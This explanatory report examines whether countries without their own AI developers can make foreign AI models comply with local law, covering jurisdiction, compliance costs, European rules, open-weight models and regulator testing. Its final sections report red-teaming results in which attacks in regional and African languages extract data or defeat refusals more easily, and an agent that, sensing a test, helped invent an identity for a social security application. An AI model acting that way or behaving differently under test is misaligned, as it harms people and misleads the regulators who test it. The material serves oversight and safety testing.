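# Whether Countries Outside the Major AI Hubs Can Enforce Requirements on Foreign AI Models

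## What it means to enforce a rule on a model built abroad

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people almost everywhere use them. A student in Nairobi, a court clerk in Brasília and a bank in Manila can all use the same system, which one company trained in California and can alter or switch off from there. Governments elsewhere want these systems to respect local law on elections, children, consumers and personal data. Many have written statutes, decrees, guidelines and strategies, but they may be unable to make a foreign company comply. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the best of their time. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counted 193 countries with no frontier developer of their own "to tax and regulate".

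### The power to prescribe and the power to enforce

International lawyers distinguish the power to prescribe, the legal authority to make rules covering conduct abroad, from the power to enforce, the practical ability to compel obedience. States make such rules quite freely, but their power to enforce them mostly stops at the border, because no state may send its police or bailiffs into another's territory without consent.

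The classic case began in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and several Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice held the next year that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. But Turkey could reach him only because the *Lotus* had sailed on to Constantinople. If the ship had gone to Marseille instead, Turkish law would still have covered the officer, but he could have ignored it while he stayed in France.

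Suppose a parliament requires every chatbot available to its citizens to refuse to invent quotations from election candidates, and fines companies that break the rule. A company in California serves 300,000 people in that country over the internet but has no office, staff or property there. The law covers the company, and a local court may well rule against it. But the court would have nothing to seize, and American courts do not generally collect other countries' fines. The company may still comply, but for reasons other than the judgment, such as the value of the market, fear of being blocked or agreement with the rule.

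### Who is within reach

Several parties stand between the laboratory and the user, and a typical state has much more power over some of them than others.

The developer trains the model and controls its data and its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. For almost every country, the developer's staff and money are abroad, and usually its machines are too. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites a count of more than 4,438 data centers in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. Having a data center within its borders would give a government only limited help, because seizing the computers that run a finished model does not provide the means to retrain it. The developer's home government has more leverage. Leicht describes how the Trump administration used export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the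 Claude models, and in effect cut off global access to one of them.

The provider puts the system on the market under its own name. OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT, but a company in Lagos that sells a tutoring app built on OpenAI's model is only a provider. Most foreign providers offer a hosted service, which runs on computers they control, so they can change what users in one country see without changing the model. This makes them the companies a regulator would most like to give orders to. The regulator's chances of enforcing an order depend on commercial facts, such as whether the company has a local subsidiary, staff who can receive the order, or subscription payments that pass through local banks. The Lagos company is easy to reach, but it can only change its own instructions and filters or switch to another model.

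The service then has to reach people's phones. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, are foreign companies, but they can remove an app from a single country's store. Telecom operators are an easier target. They hold state licences and own masts and cables in the country, so a regulator can punish them directly if they refuse an order to block an address. App stores and operators can only block the service or let it through, and can't change a chatbot's answers.

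A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or a ministry. It is usually local, so the state can inspect it, fine it, revoke its licence or, if it is a public body, instruct it. The deployer can add human checks, warn its customers, demand better terms from its supplier or stop using the system, but it cannot retrain a model it rents. The last party in the chain is the user, who is subject to the state's criminal law but is one of thousands or millions.

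A state can usually enforce rules more easily against people and companies closer to the user's end of the supply chain, but they are usually less able to change the model. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's further involvement. The developer cannot recall the copies, and the state can enforce its rules only against those who run one on its own territory.

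### Levels of effect, and who caused them

When a government announces a success against a foreign AI company, the company may have done anything from providing a new contact address to retraining its model. A five-level scale, applied here to the imaginary election law, distinguishes these results.

| Level of effect | What changes | What the company does about the election law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ignores it |
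| 1 | Documents, contacts or payments | Names a local contact, files a report or pays the fine |
| 2 | Data storage or availability of the service | Moves local users' data into the country, or withdraws the chatbot |
| 3 | Behaviour of the service in that country | Makes the chatbot refuse invented quotations for users there |
| 4 | Behaviour of the model everywhere | Retrains the model so that it refuses them for all users |

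The levels rank requirements by how deeply they affect the product, not by how much good they do. A withdrawal at level 2 may hurt citizens more than a filter at level 3, even though it leaves the model unchanged. One order can also have several effects, such as a fine and a new filter.

Attribution means showing that one country's action, rather than pressure from elsewhere, caused a change. AI companies face demands from many governments at once, along with lawsuits and bad press, and they also have their own product plans. A safeguard that appears a month after a regulator's letter may have been in development for a year. The most persuasive evidence is a change limited to one country. If a chatbot refuses a request in Brazil but grants the same one in Argentina, Brazilian pressure is the likely cause. A worldwide change doesn't allow this comparison, so level 4 is the hardest result to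 credit to any single government.

### How much of the law binds

The closest available count of the law is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). The team searched the statutes, regulations, guidelines, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. The sample includes Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Singapore, but not Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, so its figures for Southeast Asia describe only Singapore, a rich city-state. The team chose the twenty partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, and it warns against generalising from them.

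The researchers worked from primary texts published by 30 July 2026 and looked for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. They recorded provisions in four areas:

- assessment of large-scale risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

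The study found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these, with 26 and 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. They include Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, which each have a bill before the legislature, and South Africa, which had nothing that met the study's criteria after it withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

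Binding law mostly applies to parties a state could already reach, which Schwab and colleagues identify as deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. Brazil's three binding instruments are a good example because none is a general AI law. The council that administers the courts issued one, which governs the courts' own use of AI. The electoral court issued another, which applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material but not to the developer whose model produced it. The third is part of criminal law.

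The paper is inconsistent about which jurisdictions impose binding evaluation duties on model developers. According to its abstract, none outside the EU does, but section 5.4 counts two binding provisions that reach the entity that built the model: Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. A later passage also credits South Korea with binding evaluation duties, so the abstract is probably wrong. On either reading, none of the seven African, Latin American and Southeast Asian states in the sample has such a duty in force.

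The 22 percent figure calls for caution for other reasons. Each section of an instrument normally makes one entry, so a long law tends to count for more than a short one. The count also leaves out court rulings and most general laws that do not mention AI, although a data protection or consumer authority may be able to use such general laws against a chatbot. It covers only what the texts require, and does not measure enforcement or compliance.

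A Chilean expert the team interviewed gave an example of how far the two can diverge. The national consumer agency issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry resisted at first, and chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. That would be a level 3 effect, achieved through local deployers and without binding law. The attribution is weak because it rests on one interviewee, and the same businesses may have been following disclosure rules or habits from abroad.

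A second survey, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), covers far more countries in less legal detail. It assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 and found that 78 percent of frameworks in the Global South were non-binding, against 42 percent in the Global North. It counts each topic covered in a country rather than each document, so one broad law can count many times.

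Southern governments' frameworks covered an average of 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. But of the 76 cases in which protection became enforceable between the two editions, only nine were in the South. The EU AI Act accounts for 51 of them, because the index counts it separately for each member state and topic. Without those 51, the South's share is larger but still a minority, at nine of 25.

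Such counts depend heavily on which provisions a survey includes. Adams and colleagues describe a 2025 Peruvian decree, which prohibits manipulative uses of AI, as a rare binding framework in the Global South. Schwab and colleagues count only provisions tied to general-purpose AI, and in Peru they found a criminal statute but no duties to assess, evaluate or report. Neither team checked whether a foreign company changed its product. Schwab's team covered only three African states. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) counted about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, all of them soft law, which creates no enforceable duties on its own.

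### What a state without a developer can hope for

A country with few AI laws may still have considerable power to enforce them. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, a December 2024 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that "deployer states", essentially all countries except the few that build models, can enforce AI rules more easily than they could enforce rules on social media platforms. A few giants run the platforms, but the three expect many small and medium firms to adapt existing AI models to particular businesses, because doing so takes about as much effort as ordinary software development. A state can fine firms on its own soil without foreign help. Firms that have paid to comply have a reason to act against rivals that have not, and a regulator loses fewer of its experts to the companies it oversees when those companies are small.

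According to the paper, this advantage holds only where deployment stays diverse and competitive. It also applies much more to a bank's customer-service bot than to ChatGPT on a private phone, where no local business stands between the provider and the user.

They concede that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules on developers abroad. They want deployer states to act together through international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote, and to let the EU give the resulting standards legal weight. This approach has produced little so far. Schwab and colleagues report that there is still no harmonised standard for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

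Leicht agrees that countries should govern how they deploy models, but he thinks going further is a mistake. Schwab and colleagues report his view that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international instrument can bind a United States government that insists on sovereignty over its own AI industry. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that once a foreign rule starts to hurt a developer, the developer can appeal to Washington and use its own economic weight. He argues that such rules worked best when mid-level officials could settle them quietly, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers could instead work on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they can compete and even lead.

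Schwab and colleagues reply that the states they mapped have already made the shift Leicht recommends, since most of what those states have written concerns deployment. That is a fair description of the texts, but the states may have focused on deployment because it was all they could regulate, not because they preferred it.

Leicht's main evidence is the EU. If a market of that size struggles to bind American developers, Kenya or Peru acting alone should struggle more. But Leicht also grants that a condition of entry works as regulation of development when the market is vital to the developer and a separate product for it is infeasible. This is how supporters of the "Brussels Effect" expect EU rules to spread beyond Europe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a company would lose by leaving a given country and how cheaply it can make a version of its product for that country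 alone.

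## How a developer changes a model for one country, and when it complies

The cost of adapting a chatbot for one country depends on which part the company has to change. A chatbot consists of a trained model and several layers of ordinary software around it, and the software is much easier to vary by country. The imaginary election law requires chatbots to refuse to invent quotations from candidates, and a company could try to comply by changing almost any of these layers.

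### From training data to withdrawal

The most expensive way to change a model is to change its training data. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces example safety measures from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and they include removing material from the data before training. To change an existing model this way, the developer would have to filter the data and retrain from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. For the election law, that money would probably be wasted, because a model that has learned how politicians talk can invent a quotation without having seen a fake one. The change would also affect every user of the new model, unless the developer kept the old one running for users in other countries.

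Developers then train the model further on examples of good and bad answers. The Code's examples include teaching a model to refuse certain requests at this stage. This further training costs far less than starting again, and a developer can do it on a copy to make a national version. OpenAI did something similar for a language when it opened its Tokyo office in 2024, offering a version of GPT-4 customised for Japanese. But a second model needs its own tests and computers, and the developer has to repeat the work whenever it replaces the main one. It may prefer to train the refusal into its main model, which would apply the change in every country.

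A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation. The provider can add a paragraph for users in one country within hours and at almost no cost. But the model may not always follow it, and persistent users can sometimes persuade it to ignore the paragraph. Businesses that rent the model to build their own products usually write their own instructions, so the new paragraph would not apply to those products.

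Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. A provider can apply a filter to traffic from just one country. To comply with the election law, the filter would have to recognise invented quotations in every local language, and it would mistakenly block some satire and miss some fakes.

An even cruder method is to switch off a feature by location. For the length of an election campaign, the provider might disable image generation or block all questions about candidates. It locates users by their internet addresses, phone numbers or payment cards, but people can often get around the restriction by routing their connection through another country. The provider can use the same technique to withdraw the whole service. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* mentions that ChatGPT does not operate in some countries. Withdrawal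 takes little engineering, but the company gives up the market.

A general promise to modify a chatbot, like the one xAI made about Grok in the Philippines, could mean a change at almost any of these layers.

OpenAI's localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), describes localized versions of ChatGPT that still draw on a global model, including a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Under the policy, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT should tell the user in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why. Some limits apply everywhere, such as a ban on using the models for persecution or mass surveillance.

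This policy allows OpenAI to comply with the election law, since refusing to invent a quotation does not distort facts. It would conflict with a law that required the chatbot to repeat the government's account of a disputed election. But OpenAI wrote the policy and can change it, and the statement does not specify which layers the company alters for a given country.

A wealthy government may be able to get a national version by doing business with the developer. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT adapted to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates. Few countries in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America have as much to offer a developer in return.

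### The choice between complying, defying and withdrawing

Suppose a state demands a change from a foreign company. Let V be the value of the country's market to the company, C the cost of complying, p the probability that the state enforces its demand, and L the company's loss if it does. The company has three options:

- complying yields V − C
- defying yields V − pL, on average
- withdrawing yields 0

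The company complies when the cost of the change (C) is less than both the value of the country's market to the company (V) and the expected penalty (pL). A state therefore cannot obtain a change that costs the company more than either amount.

In this invented example, the market is worth $30 million to the company and the chance of enforcement is one in two. A filter that satisfies the law costs $2 million, and retraining the model costs $60 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars for a small and a large penalty.

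| Demand | Loss if enforced (L) | Comply | Defy | Withdraw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 20 | 28 | 20 | 0 | Comply |
| Retraining | 20 | −30 | 20 | 0 | Defy |
| Filter | 80 | 28 | −10 | 0 | Comply |
| Retraining | 80 | −30 | −10 | 0 | Withdraw |

The company will add the filter the state requires if the penalty is above $4 million. No penalty will make it retrain the model, because retraining costs twice what the market is worth. If the state demands retraining and raises the penalty, L, above $60 million, the expected loss exceeds the value of the market and the company leaves.

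If the company has no local staff or assets, the state may only be able to punish it by blocking the service. L is then about the same as V, and the company has no reason to leave before it is blocked. In the example, the company would still earn $15 million on average by defying the state, so it would accept only demands that cost less than $15 million.

Several countries can do better by making the same demand, because the developer pays for retraining only once. If seven countries like this one all demanded the same retraining, each with the smaller penalty of $20 million, complying would yield 210 − 60 = $150 million and defying 210 − 70 = $140 million, so the developer would retrain. With six countries, both choices would yield the same amount. This works only if one retrained model satisfies every country, which is unlikely if each has its own list of forbidden answers.

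The formula leaves out a lot. The company has to guess p, which is lower if a block would also hurt the state's own users and businesses. Giving in to one government may encourage others to ask for the same, which adds to C. A market where the company earns little now may be worth keeping because it could grow.

The formula also treats the demand as fixed, but companies can try to change it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that companies sometimes try to capture the regulatory framework, while governments compete to shape AI rules in their own interests. Lancieri expects this to force a trade-off between letting companies exploit differences among national laws and splitting the market into incompatible regimes.

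### What the markets are worth

Brazil has the best-documented market in the three regions. OpenAI (2026) described the country as one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users when it launched commercial operations there in August 2026. Brazilians were sending about 215 million messages a day, roughly one per inhabitant, and the number of users had nearly doubled in a year. Brazil also had the second-largest number of developers using OpenAI's API. The new São Paulo office puts OpenAI staff and a local business within reach of Brazilian authorities, so it may raise p and L as well as V.

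Brazil's rank depends heavily on its population. OpenAI (2026) ranked it 42nd in the world by messages per person in the first quarter of the year, with Mexico 54th and Tanzania 96th. The software vendor Elfsight, quoting the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, gives Brazil 5.47 percent of ChatGPT's web traffic and the United States 19.9 percent. These shares deserve little weight, because the same page says the American share "declined" from 17 percent to 19.9 percent, which is an increase.

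User and message counts are also a poor guide to revenue. ChatGPT's user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, and OpenAI points to its free and low-cost plans there.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm, gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026 but does not break it down by country. A country that supplied one-thousandth of that revenue would bring in about $17 million a quarter, and less than that in profit. That could easily justify building a simple filter, but probably not training a new frontier model.

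Comparable figures for Indonesia and Nigeria are scarce, and both markets may become much more valuable in the future. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted in July 2025 that Nigeria had over 19,000 technology start-ups and would probably be the world's third most populous country by 2050. The largest American cloud companies had not yet built a full-scale data center there. A company that expects Nigeria's market to grow may accept stricter requirements than its current sales there would justify, but regulators cannot easily find out how much stricter.

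### Relying on European rules

A state whose own market is too small to obtain a change may still benefit if a larger one has already demanded it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect. In the summary given by *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, the EU adopts ambitious product standards and so pushes standards up in markets elsewhere. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide because it suits them, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into law. Bradford set five conditions:

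- the market is too large for companies to give up
- its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules
- they are willing to set strict ones
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers
- the product is not divisible, meaning that one strict version for the whole world costs less than separate versions

The EU has about 450 million consumers, who will not move abroad to escape the AI Act. Whether the EU can enforce the Act is less certain. The EU AI Act Newsletter said that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and seek restrictions or a recall. A month later the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear.

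Few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, found AI laws based on the European model in Peru and similar drafts only in Brazil and Canada. That count leaves out the comprehensive bills that Schwab and colleagues found pending in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

Researchers disagree most about divisibility. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought a de facto effect particularly likely among large American technology companies with systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more sceptical in an April 2026 article summarised by Schwab and colleagues. He contrasted AI with data protection, where firms rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data to obey the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and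 then had no economic reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, he argued, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and customers elsewhere the minimum. Maintaining both tiers costs little because the model, which is the expensive part, is already built.

Christoph made an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where European rules might eventually force developers to change the model itself if the EU specified those rules early enough. M. V. Iradukunda had already made a stronger claim in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argued that companies that sign the Code of Practice would apply it worldwide, because its safety measures affect the whole model and customising models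 for each market costs too much.

The Code's example measures give each of them some support. Filtering the training data and teaching a model to refuse both alter the model. But Iradukunda's "throughout" is too strong, because the list also includes filters on inputs and outputs and limits on who may use a model, which a company could apply to European traffic alone.

A company would still have little reason to limit some of these protections to Europe. The Code's safety chapter mainly covers severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and someone could use an unfiltered account in another country to prepare an attack on Europe. Christoph's argument is more convincing for disclosure duties, because a company can easily provide different documents for the same model in different countries.

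Kenya could therefore benefit from a level 4 effect without any bargaining power of its own, if European rules caused a developer to train a refusal into its global model. The refusal might work less reliably in Swahili than in the languages in which the developer tested it, and Kenya would have no vote on whether the EU relaxed the rule. The Code offers much less for the election law, because the EU has no particular reason to protect Kenyan candidates from invented quotations, and a company could limit any filter it built for European elections to Europe.

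Safety reports written for the EU could also help a small regulator that cannot afford to test models itself. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that companies can prepare these reports for the EU alone or in a form that other regulators can use. It proposes that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, require a standard summary of each evaluation. The summary would include the version tested, the testers' access to the model, their methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator elsewhere could then decide whether the evaluation met its own standard without repeating it.

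Christoph thinks this would work best for countries that import AI, since countries hoping to build their own AI industry may prefer to develop their own evaluators. When he wrote in February 2026, the shared methods did not exist, and a regulator in Singapore could not easily reuse a report written for the AI Office.

Iradukunda proposes sending information the other way. A state would record serious AI incidents under the Code's harm categories and share them with the AI Office, which can investigate a provider and require a remedy. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements, and that the Office has too few resources for its task. Kenya belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes through which it could send such reports, but it has not yet set up the incident-reporting channel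 promised in its national strategy. The Office's powers cover only the EU market, so Kenya would benefit only if the provider fixed the model everywhere. The provider could instead withdraw the model from Europe or add a filter that applies only there.

### Models that anyone can download

The calculation assumes that the company still controls its product, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people download it. Whoever runs a copy chooses its filters and standing instructions. The developer may earn nothing from these copies, so V can be close to zero. If the developer has no other business in the country, pL is close to zero too, and it loses almost nothing by ignoring a demand. Even a developer willing to comply could only publish a corrected version and hope that people switched to it.

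The EU has the same difficulty. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that open-source providers declare their own compliance, regulators cannot verify it, and developers outside the EU face no meaningful consequences if they ignore the rules. The think tank interface notes that the Code's transparency chapter exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. A small state that relies on the EU would therefore get the least help with open-source models.

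Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2025 that the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had become the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil, within weeks of its release, and had passed 125 million downloads worldwide. The app is a hosted service, which DeepSeek can filter and a state can block. Its download figures exclude copies of the parameters that businesses download and run themselves, although the figures are often taken as a measure of open-weight use. No one can count those copies reliably.

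Such use is likely to be substantial in all three regions. Users pay only for computing power, and the licences generally let them modify the models. Alibaba, another Chinese company, advertises 119 languages and dialects for its Qwen3 models, including Burmese, while the American company Meta advertises twelve for Llama 4. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the gap in ability is as wide as the gap in numbers, but takes the numbers as a sign that Chinese companies are paying more attention to these markets.

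Companies can also retrain an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, which they cannot do with a hosted service. A bank in Jakarta can download a Qwen model and train it to follow Indonesian law without asking Alibaba, and the Indonesian authorities can fine the bank if it doesn't. That would change the behaviour of a service in the country, which is a level 3 effect. But a person with a good enough computer can also train the refusals out, and the authorities would have to identify that person before they could act.

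## How a regulator can tell whether a model has changed

The p in the formula for a company's choice was the probability that the state enforces its demand. A state can punish a breach only if it notices one, so p depends on detection as well as on courts and political will. In the invented market, the filter cost the company $2 million and the smaller penalty was $20 million. If the regulator had a one-in-twenty chance of detecting a breach and punished every one it detected, the expected penalty would be $1 million, and the company would save money by promising the filter and not building it. With a one-in-five chance, the expected penalty would be $4 million, and building the filter would be cheaper. Likewise, the Philippines cannot hold xAI to its promise about Grok unless it can check what Grok now does.

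### Testing a service from outside

Regulators can rarely inspect a hosted model's parameters or the filters around it, but like any user, they can send it requests and read the answers. To check compliance with the imaginary election law, a regulator would first define what counts as a breach. It would then write several hundred requests of the kind the law covers, in the languages voters use and with the names of real candidates, parties and towns.

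Translating an English test is cheaper but less reliable. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by Vij, Chua and colleagues, describes a ten-language test by the international network of AI safety institutes, to which Kenya belongs. One prompt concerned infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators judged answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested how a model responds to infringement.

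The regulator should send the requests from ordinary local accounts and connections. A provider can filter by location, so a test sent from a server abroad may measure another country's version. It can also treat accounts it knows are official more carefully than others. The regulator should also send each request several times, because a model may not give the same answer twice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean regulator, reports in its *Challenge Report* (2026) that identical prompts produced a leak of protected data on one attempt and a refusal on another.

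Testers often use another model to score the answers, but in the network's test the scoring model and the human readers disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. The most common reason was that the scoring model accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. In Swahili, it also failed to classify an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as a refusal. A regulator therefore needs native speakers to read at least a good sample of the answers.

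The regulator should run the whole test before it issues an order, again after the company says it has complied, and after every later update. It should also run the test in another country to see whether any change is limited to its own market. If a chatbot's rate of invented quotations falls from 10 to 2 percent in Kenya after a Kenyan order but stays at 10 percent in Tanzania, the order is the likely cause. Swahili is an official language in both countries, so most of the test could stay the same.

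### How many prompts are enough

If the service breaks the rule in a share r of relevant requests, n independent random prompts have a (1 − r)^n chance of producing no breach. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breach, (1 − r)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r).

| Breach rate (r) | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a breach | Prompts for a 99% chance |
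|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a service breaks a rule in a fraction r of requests, a regulator needs roughly 3 divided by r prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breach. A clean result does not prove that the company has complied. A service that invents a quotation once in a thousand requests would pass a 299-prompt test about 74 percent of the time. If voters sent it 100,000 such requests during a campaign, it would invent about 100 quotations.

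The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what people ask, so 299 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 299 different questions. It also assumes perfect scoring. If the scorer misses one breach in five, a true rate of 1 percent looks like 0.8 percent, and the regulator needs 373 prompts instead of 299. The regulator also needs a separate sample for each language.

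Measuring an improvement takes more prompts than catching a single breach. The regulator needs about 430 prompts in each sample to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 10 percent breach rate from a 5 percent one, at the usual 5 percent significance level. A before-and-after comparison in two countries would produce about 1,700 answers, which a small office with a few native speakers could probably manage.

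### What ordinary prompts miss

Random prompts show how often ordinary users will encounter a breach, but are much less useful for predicting what a determined person can get out of the system by rewording a request until one version works. Testers look for those failures by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

IMDA has organised two red-teaming challenges with partner institutes across Asia. The first brought 54 specialists from nine countries to Singapore in late 2024 to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and a Llama model from Meta. The companies had agreed to the tests. The testers did not know which model they were using. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a method that other countries could copy. The partners agreed which biases mattered in each country, then designed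 a scoring system for the testers, trained annotators to judge the answers, and analysed the results.

The testers flagged 2,209 answers, and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Although the testers were playing well-meaning users, they needed only one prompt for 86.1 percent of the accepted answers. Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the accepted answers and English for the rest. These shares don't show how often attempts in each language succeeded, and IMDA warns that the testers' own fluency affected them.

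The second challenge, in January 2026, was more adversarial. More than 80 testers from 14 countries, ten of them in Southeast Asia, tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps, in English and in a regional language. Attacks that exploited how a model breaks text into pieces succeeded in 52.54 percent of attempts in regional languages and 21.59 percent in English. Attacks that depended on a model missing the intent behind a phrase also worked more often in regional languages (58.90 percent against 48.15 percent). Attacks that hid the request inside another task worked about equally well in both. Attacks using social and cultural cues worked less often in regional languages (26.26 percent against 37.56 percent).

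IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports one comparison in which a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract data from an app in English, while one simple question was enough in Khmer. Vietnamese testers found a quick method in their own language, but it did not work as well in others, such as Malay. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a test in a neighbour's language covers its own. The apps ran on two open-weight models and were built for the exercise, so the figures do not measure any live chatbot.

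Any test result also goes out of date when the provider changes the model, which it can do without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes using services that report how probable the model considered each piece of text it produced. The researchers repeatedly request a single piece and compare the average probabilities over time. This method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. If a service does not report these probabilities, a regulator can compare samples of the model's writing from different dates, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes. With either method, the regulator would know when to repeat its test, but not whether the chatbot had become better or worse at obeying the law. The probability method might also miss a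 new filter outside the model.

Checking a local business that runs an open-weight model is easier. If a bank in Jakarta says it uses an approved version, the regulator can run its own copy and compare its answers with the bank's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for this that is meant to work even when a provider tries to evade it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same network's trial of agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One agent, told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, complied while describing the exercise as a simulation and urging responsible use. In English alone, the testers counted at least seven cases in which an agent appeared to detect that its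 surroundings were artificial. Here the agents did harmful things they might have refused to do in reality. A model could also behave better under test, which would lead a regulator to pass a service that breaks the rule in ordinary use. Everyday requests to the live service probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a laboratory simulation does.

### How well safeguards work in local languages

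The network's ten-language test used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human readers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Answers in most languages scored slightly lower than those in English, though on privacy the English answers scored lower than those in several other languages.

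Kenya's AI institute evaluated the Kiswahili answers and found that the models mixed in English, repeated the question or answered a different one, and sometimes gave part of a harmful answer before refusing. One model's answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself. In some categories the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 percentage points. The network did not disclose which results belonged to which model, so Kenya could not have used the published figures against either developer. The results also came from a single run with few annotators.

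Kenya had a larger part in the agent trial, writing ten fraud tasks involving phishing and impersonation. Each language had 156 tasks. The larger model passed 46 percent on average and the smaller one 23 percent, but an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools, so these rates partly measure competence. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 40 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The larger model did best in English but the smaller one did not, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

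Studies of African languages have found larger gaps. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two Llama models and Aya 101 refused none of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, although they refused a significant proportion in English. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Yet some models produced little harmful material in Yoruba because they barely understood the prompts. Such a model could look safe in a test and become dangerous once an update improved its Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts and resisted most attacks in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, so a model can both understand these languages and resist most attacks in them. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

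Akinode, Li and Hamidouche (2026) tested seven African languages in *TukaBench* and also found fewer refusals than in English, with the fewest when they adapted the prompts to African settings. They counted prompts the models misunderstood separately from refusals and successful attacks, and a regulator should do the same.

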